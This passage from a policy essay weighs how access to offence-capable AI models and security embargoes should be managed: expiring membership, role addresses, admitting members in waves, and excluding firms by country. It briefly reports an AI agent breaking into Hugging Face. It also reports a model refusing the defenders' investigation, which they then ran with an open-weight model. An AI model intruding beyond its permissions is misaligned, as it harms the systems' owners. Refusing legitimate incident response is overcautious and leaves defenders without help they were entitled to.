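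The leak formula supports a fixed end date. The Xen embargo of 2012 supports one less clearly, because extending it brought rumours but also a better fix. A sensible rule would allow a delay only when the fix itself is faulty, and would give the decision to someone whom participants can't easily pressure. In December 2025, Beulich's *embargo control and crediting of discoverer* proposed that the security team, rather than the discoverer, control late changes once the list has the advisory. Xen adopted this in January 2026, more than thirteen years after the 2012 embargo.

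Membership should expire too. Xen's change history records dozens of organisations joining the list but only four companies leaving since 2015. An AI programme could close each account after a set period unless the participant shows that it still needs the model.

Individual credentials help mainly after a leak, when they can help trace its source. Microsoft traced the 2012 MAPP leak within two months because the code carried identifying marks. By contrast, nobody has established which vendor Hack4life's documents came from or which VINCE account exposed the CUPS report. There is no evidence that credentials prevent leaks, although people may be more careful when an organiser can identify them.

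Shared addresses are also useful. In 2012 one vendor had a single employee on the Xen list, and its security team heard nothing at first. Xen now requires a role address, such as security@example.com, so that an organisation doesn't drop off the list when somebody leaves. A model's developer can use a role address for notices and a personal login for each user.

#### Measures that are only plausible

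It makes sense to limit the number of users as well as the number of organisations, because each login can be stolen. But nobody has compared leak rates at organisations with few and many users, so no one knows whether Anthropic's limit of 25 users in its top tier is much safer than its limit of 75 in the tier below.

The case for admitting participants in waves also rests mostly on reasoning. OpenSSL told distributors late in its January 2026 embargo, but the embargo might well have held if it had told them earlier. A first wave can reveal weak security rules before more organisations depend on them. Waves also make the benefit of access measurable, because some firms have access while others do not, a difference that Mosk's estimates rely on.

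Xen's experience shows the danger of admitting members in a hurry, although no leak is known to have resulted. Between 26 September and 1 October 2014, as the second embargo was ending, the project added 27 organisations to its list. The security team searched applicants' websites to check whether they used Xen, and later called this unworkable, especially in a crisis. Today applicants must link to public evidence, and the team must reject incomplete applications.

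Fast rediscovery is a reason to admit successive waves of members close together. Glasswing's first members had about twenty weeks before the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and those admitted in June had about twelve.

It also seems wise to agree beforehand what happens if secrecy ends early. Xen's policy is to publish immediately if attackers are already using a flaw, and it expects others to do the same. The Dirty Frag participants had a similar agreement, but it led to both flaws being released together. A better agreement would cover each flaw separately.

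For an AI model, the plan should let the developer cut off one user, one organisation or one country. That might have let American defenders keep their access during the June 2026 suspension, though checking every user's nationality at short notice could have been impossible.

### The cost of exclusion

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that the defensive benefit of a small, closed programme is narrow and depends on the developer's private decisions. Early access would help some of those left out more than others.

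Maintainers of small open-source projects perhaps have the best claim to access. One volunteer's library may be part of thousands of products, and a project with one or two readers has few people who could leak. Under the admission rule, many of these projects should qualify before a medium-sized company does. Selection by size works against them, as in Xen's rule of thumb, which favours projects with two or three active developers and would probably exclude a lone developer who works a few hours a month.

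Maintainers lack time most of all, and access to a model gives them more flaws to fix. Anthropic committed only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations at the launch, as well as credits for using the model. Tested patches and paid maintenance would help volunteers more than further credits.

Smaller distributors that only repackage another distributor's work have a weaker claim to early notice, because they can't ship a fix before that distributor does. Openwall generally excludes them for this reason but makes exceptions for those that can show early notice would speed up their fixes. It also requires someone to vouch for each applicant, which helps keep impostors out but makes it harder for competent newcomers with no contacts to join.

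Hospitals and utilities mostly use software that other companies write. Early notice of a flaw does little for them until the maker has a fix, and few of them have staff who could use an offence-capable model well. Most would gain more if their suppliers had access, or if a vetted security firm tested their systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* similarly distinguishes between a model that is available in principle and one that a small defender can use.

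Access can matter a great deal during an attack. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, but it refused because of its safeguards. They used an open-weight model instead, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Anthropic's two-day target for a Defense decision would be slow for a company with an intruder in its network, so a programme should verify likely victims in advance or offer an emergency route.

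Exclusion also affects outside researchers. Mosk followed people without access to Mythos who look for flaws in other companies' software, often for rewards. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Companies outside the programme therefore received some extra help and more reports to handle.

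Governments are a harder case because many both defend networks and attack those of other countries. In April the NSA reportedly had Mythos Preview while CISA, the agency responsible for protecting American infrastructure, did not. A foreign government has the same software to protect, but its intelligence service might use the model for attacks. Giving access only to named users on a civilian response team reduces that risk, but the government can still order the team to share what it finds.

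#### Excluding participants by country

Anthropic does not offer its models in China or Russia. In September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies controlled by Chinese or Russian owners, wherever those companies operate, so Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky could not have joined Glasswing. This extension came seven months before the programme, so Anthropic did not design the rule with leaks of Mythos Preview in mind.

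The best argument for such a rule is China's two-day reporting duty. If an embargoed flaw falls under that duty, the chance that a government learns of it is close to 100%, about a thousand times the risk that an ordinary member leaks it during a two-week embargo. The harm depends on what the ministry does with the reports, which is not publicly known.

The argument is weaker for access to a model. A Chinese router maker that finds a flaw in its own product has to report it whether or not it used the model to find it. The greater dangers are that a state might take over the account to search other companies' software, or that a rival developer might use the answers to train its own model. The model's developer can watch for both, though a patient state would try to look like an ordinary customer.

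One argument against excluding firms by country is that many of their users live elsewhere. The Chinese firms with the most published flaws in Mosk's sample include the router makers Tenda, TOTOLINK and TP-Link, and an attacker who takes over a badly secured router can use it to attack anyone. Mosk found no rise in Chinese firms' published flaws comparable to the one at Glasswing members, so their users probably did not get a similar improvement. Before the launch, attackers exploited 0.5% of the Chinese firms' published flaws within two months, compared with 1.8% for Glasswing members, which suggests that excluding the Chinese firms does less harm per flaw. But the exploitation records come from American sources and may miss attacks inside China.

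Nationality is also a poor guide to who leaks. The April escape came through a contractor of an American company, and screening members by country would not have prevented the break-in at vendor-sec. Xen's membership criteria don't mention nationality, and Alibaba, Huawei and Qihoo 360, a Chinese security firm, were still on its public list in January 2026, more than four years after China's reporting rule took effect.

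Microsoft's limits on MAPP members are a better approach because they apply to any partner with a legal duty to report flaws to the state. That test addresses the actual risk and lets an organiser vary what a participant receives. A participant with such a duty could be told of embargoed flaws only a few hours before the public. If the programme covers an offence-capable AI model, the participant could submit its own code for scanning and receive the findings without having an account. The state might still learn of flaws in that company's products, but it would not gain a tool for searching other companies' products.
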